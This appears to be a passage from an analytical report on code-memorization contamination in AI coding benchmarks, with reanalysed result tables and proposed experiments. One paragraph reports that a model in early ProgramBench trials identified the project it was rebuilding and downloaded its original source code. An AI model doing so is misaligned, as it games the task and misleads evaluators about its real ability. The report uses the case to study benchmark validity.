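The method can both overcount and undercount remembered functions. The later version also trained on a lot of other code, so it may have reproduced some functions because it had become better at programming. Some of the functions were already in the earlier version's training data, and the method did not count any that the earlier version had memorized too. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and it's hard to tell which is larger.

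### Readings of ProgramBench's forced language switch

On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues barred agents from using the original program's language, because a model writing Python cannot reproduce Rust code from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, while all three GPT models gained 4.2 points. The other models' scores hardly changed.

Losing access to remembered code can't raise a score, so something else must explain the GPT models' gains, and it could also have affected the Claude models. The simplest reading, that the Claude models had relied on remembered code and the GPT models had not, is therefore uncertain. It does fit the finding that larger models memorize more, because two of the three GPT models are small "mini" versions.

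Yang and colleagues suggest that models do not reliably judge which language suits a task and their own abilities. Under the restriction, the share of rebuilds in Python rose from 36 to 51 percent. The GPT models may have gained because the rule pushed them toward a language they write well, while the Claude models may have already been choosing well and been forced into a worse choice. This would explain both results without the models recalling any code. Chance seems less likely, since three models moved by the same amount in the same direction.

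In half of the ordinary runs, the agent chose a different language from the original's, so the restriction would have required no change. An average over all runs therefore understates the restriction's effect on the runs that had to change. If the GPT models chose a different language as often as the others, their overall gain of 4.2 points would be a gain of about 8 points in the affected runs, and the Claude losses would also roughly double.

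A better experiment would separate recall from a model's skill in each language. A model could rebuild some programs originally written in Go and others originally written in Rust, each in both languages. Suppose these were the average pass rates:

| Original language | Rebuilt in Go | Rebuilt in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 60% | 45% |
| Rust | 50% | 45% |

This imaginary model scores higher in Go than in Rust on both sets of programs, so it writes better Go. But the advantage is 15 points for programs originally written in Go and only 5 for the others. Skill in Go should help equally with both sets, so the extra 10 points suggest recall. They could also arise because developers tend to choose the language that suits their program.

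Like RepoZero's change of language, even this experiment would detect mainly remembered text.

### MirrorCode's memorization screen

Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs for which the screen found no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that it flagged. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

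Agents rebuilt some of the unflagged programs and failed on some of the flagged ones. This is good evidence that remembering a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding it, and therefore that MirrorCode measures more than recall.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the screen misses. Epoch AI's benchmark pages don't name the flagged programs or explain the screen, and refer readers to the full paper. A common test for memorization is to give the model the beginning of a source file and check whether it continues with the original text. The study by Meeus and colleagues shows that a screen of that type would miss most remembered logic.

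Suppose models had memorized 12 of the 25 programs, but the screen flagged only four of them. The other eight would be among the 21 unflagged programs, and the "several" successes could all come from those eight. The screen's result would be the same, even though recall could have contributed to every success.

Program size could also explain the failures on flagged programs. Models are more likely to remember recognizable parts of large, well-known projects, which are also the hardest to rebuild. An agent could remember a third of such a project and still fail to rebuild the rest. Comparing flagged and unflagged programs of similar size would be fairer, but a set of only 25 programs would contain few such pairs.

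Epoch AI expects the ability that MirrorCode measures to carry over to code that models have never seen. This is probably at least partly true, given the unflagged successes, but the benchmark does not test it directly, because models may have seen the original source code of even its private programs.

### Famous and less famous projects in Zero2Repo

Zero2Repo allows a rough comparison, because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose well-known projects for the first eleven tasks but not for the other six. They do not compare the two groups' scores, but adding up their table of results by task across all 18 combinations of model and harness gives 100 full passes in 198 runs (51 percent) on the well-known projects and 34 in 108 (31 percent) on the others.

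The difference is what one would expect if recall helped. But the two groups also contain different languages, and separating them changes the picture:

| Language | Full passes, eleven famous projects | Full passes, other six projects |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 86 of 144 (60%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| TypeScript | 3 of 18 (17%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Go | 3 of 18 (17%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| C++ | 8 of 18 (44%) | no projects |
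| C | no projects | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Zig | no projects | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| All | 100 of 198 (51%) | 34 of 108 (31%) |

The famous projects' lead comes entirely from Python. In TypeScript and Go, the only other languages in both groups, agents did better on the less famous projects. Across all non-Python projects, they fully rebuilt the famous ones in 26 percent of runs and the less famous ones in 37 percent. The Python comparison is weak because the less famous group has only one Python project, prosecheck, which also includes some JavaScript.

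Difficulty matters at least as much as language. Among the famous projects, the three with the largest test suites (js-yaml, Git LFS and Click) had 8 full passes in 54 runs. Click is one of the most widely used Python libraries, so models have almost certainly seen its code many times, but only two of the 18 combinations rebuilt it. The one-time password library, with 80 tests, had 16 full passes in 18 runs. The famous projects averaged 324 tests, compared with 371 for the others, which makes a full pass easier.

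The comparison is also less precise than it would be with 306 independent runs, because the runs cover only 17 projects and an unusually easy or hard project affects 18 runs. On average, 9.1 of the 18 combinations rebuilt a famous project and 5.7 rebuilt one of the others. If each project counts as one observation, that difference of 3.4 has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

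A less famous project can still be familiar to agents. The Zig project implements Roaring bitmaps, a compact way of storing sets of numbers that has well-known implementations in several other languages. Agents may have done so well on it because they knew those versions, even if they had never seen the Zig code. The tally therefore doesn't show whether recall had a large effect, a small one or none.

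### The Reversal Curse argument

Vetto accepts that models may have trained on the original code for its ProgramBench-style tasks. It argues that a model that has seen the code may still be unable to recall it from the program's behavior.

Vetto compares this with the Reversal Curse, a weakness of language models in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. For example, it may correctly name an actor's mother but fail to name the actor when asked for the mother's son. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the weakness is a form of the binding problem, the question of how a mind or network joins separate pieces of information into one concept. If so, a model might have learned both a program's code and its behavior without connecting the two.

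Vetto sells tasks built from public code, so it benefits if contamination matters little, but part of its argument is clearly right. Meeus and colleagues gave models the first lines of functions from their training data, which should be the easiest way to trigger recall, and the models still reproduced only a few percent.

The best reply is that the agent can first identify the program and then recall the code that goes with the name. In early ProgramBench trials with internet access, Yang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 take the first step. It identified the GitHub project it was rebuilding, typically from the program's help text, and then downloaded the source code. Without internet access, an agent can't download the code, but it can still identify the program.

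ProgramBench instructs agents to work only from what they observe, even if they recognize the program. This rules out looking up the code, but a model cannot set aside what it learned in training. When Blanchard asked Claude to work from memory, it described chardet's old design in considerable detail, so a library's name can be enough for a model to recall a good deal of its logic.

Another weakness of the analogy is that open-source projects often keep their tests, which are examples of behavior, in the same repository as the code. A model may therefore have seen the behavior and the code together many times, unlike a fact that appears in only one direction. The argument also does not apply to Commit0 or NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent starts with the names of the functions and a description of what they do.

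Benchmark teams could easily check for recall by asking the agent to name the original program after each run. If agents did much better on the programs they recognized than on others of similar size and difficulty, that would suggest recall. It would not prove it, because agents might also have more general knowledge about well-known kinds of software.

### Experiments that could separate recall from skill

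The cleanest experiment would control what the model trains on. Suppose a company has 40 working libraries that it has never published. Researchers divide them at random into two groups of 20 and make two copies of a partly trained model. Each copy trains on one group and otherwise receives identical training. Both copies then rebuild all 40 libraries, and the researchers calculate:

```text
effect of recall =
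    average pass rate on libraries the copy trained on
  − average pass rate on libraries only the other copy trained on
```

If the averages were 70 and 62 percent, recall would account for 8 points. Each library is in both averages, so its difficulty and language cancel out. Both copies also train on the same amount of new code, so they should end up with similar programming ability. This design removes the main weakness of the before-and-after comparison by Meeus and colleagues.

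The same design could measure how recall grows with popularity, by including some libraries in the training data once and others a hundred times. It could also separate remembered text from remembered logic, by including some libraries only as translations into another programming language, so the model could learn their logic but not their original text.

None of the benchmark teams discussed here has run this experiment. It requires training a model, and a result for a small open model might not hold for the largest ones. But the developers of the leading models could add a few dozen unpublished libraries to their training data at little extra cost.

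An easier method is to change the software. *Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given altered programming problems often still produced answers resembling the memorized solutions to the originals. A benchmark could do the same by changing some of a library's rules in both the specification and the tests. For example, the new specification for `slugify` could require underscores and a limit of 52 characters. An agent that still used hyphens or cut the text at 47 characters would be relying on memory instead of its instructions.

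This method can show that recall causes errors, but it is less useful for measuring how much recall helps. An agent that remembered the whole library could make the few changes correctly and get a perfect score. The remembered code would stop being useful only if the changes affected much of the design.

New libraries are the most practical option for teams that cannot train models. Yang and colleagues plan to base future versions of Zero2Repo on the most recently published projects, and on private ones where possible. The new projects would need to match the famous ones in language, size and number of tests, or the comparison would have the same problems as the tally above. Teams would also have to replace them regularly, since each new generation of models may have trained on the previous set.

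A team could also compare two models from the same company, one trained before a library was published and one trained after. The newer model will probably do better even without recall, so the team would need to compare its improvement on that library with its improvement on older libraries that both models could have seen. If it improved much more on the recent library, recall would be a likely reason.

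Private code avoids the problem of public copies, but outsiders cannot check the tasks, and the code may still enter training data. Meeus and colleagues note that AI developers increasingly collect training data from users' coding sessions. A model may therefore already have been trained on a company's unpublished library if the company's programmers used an AI assistant to write it.
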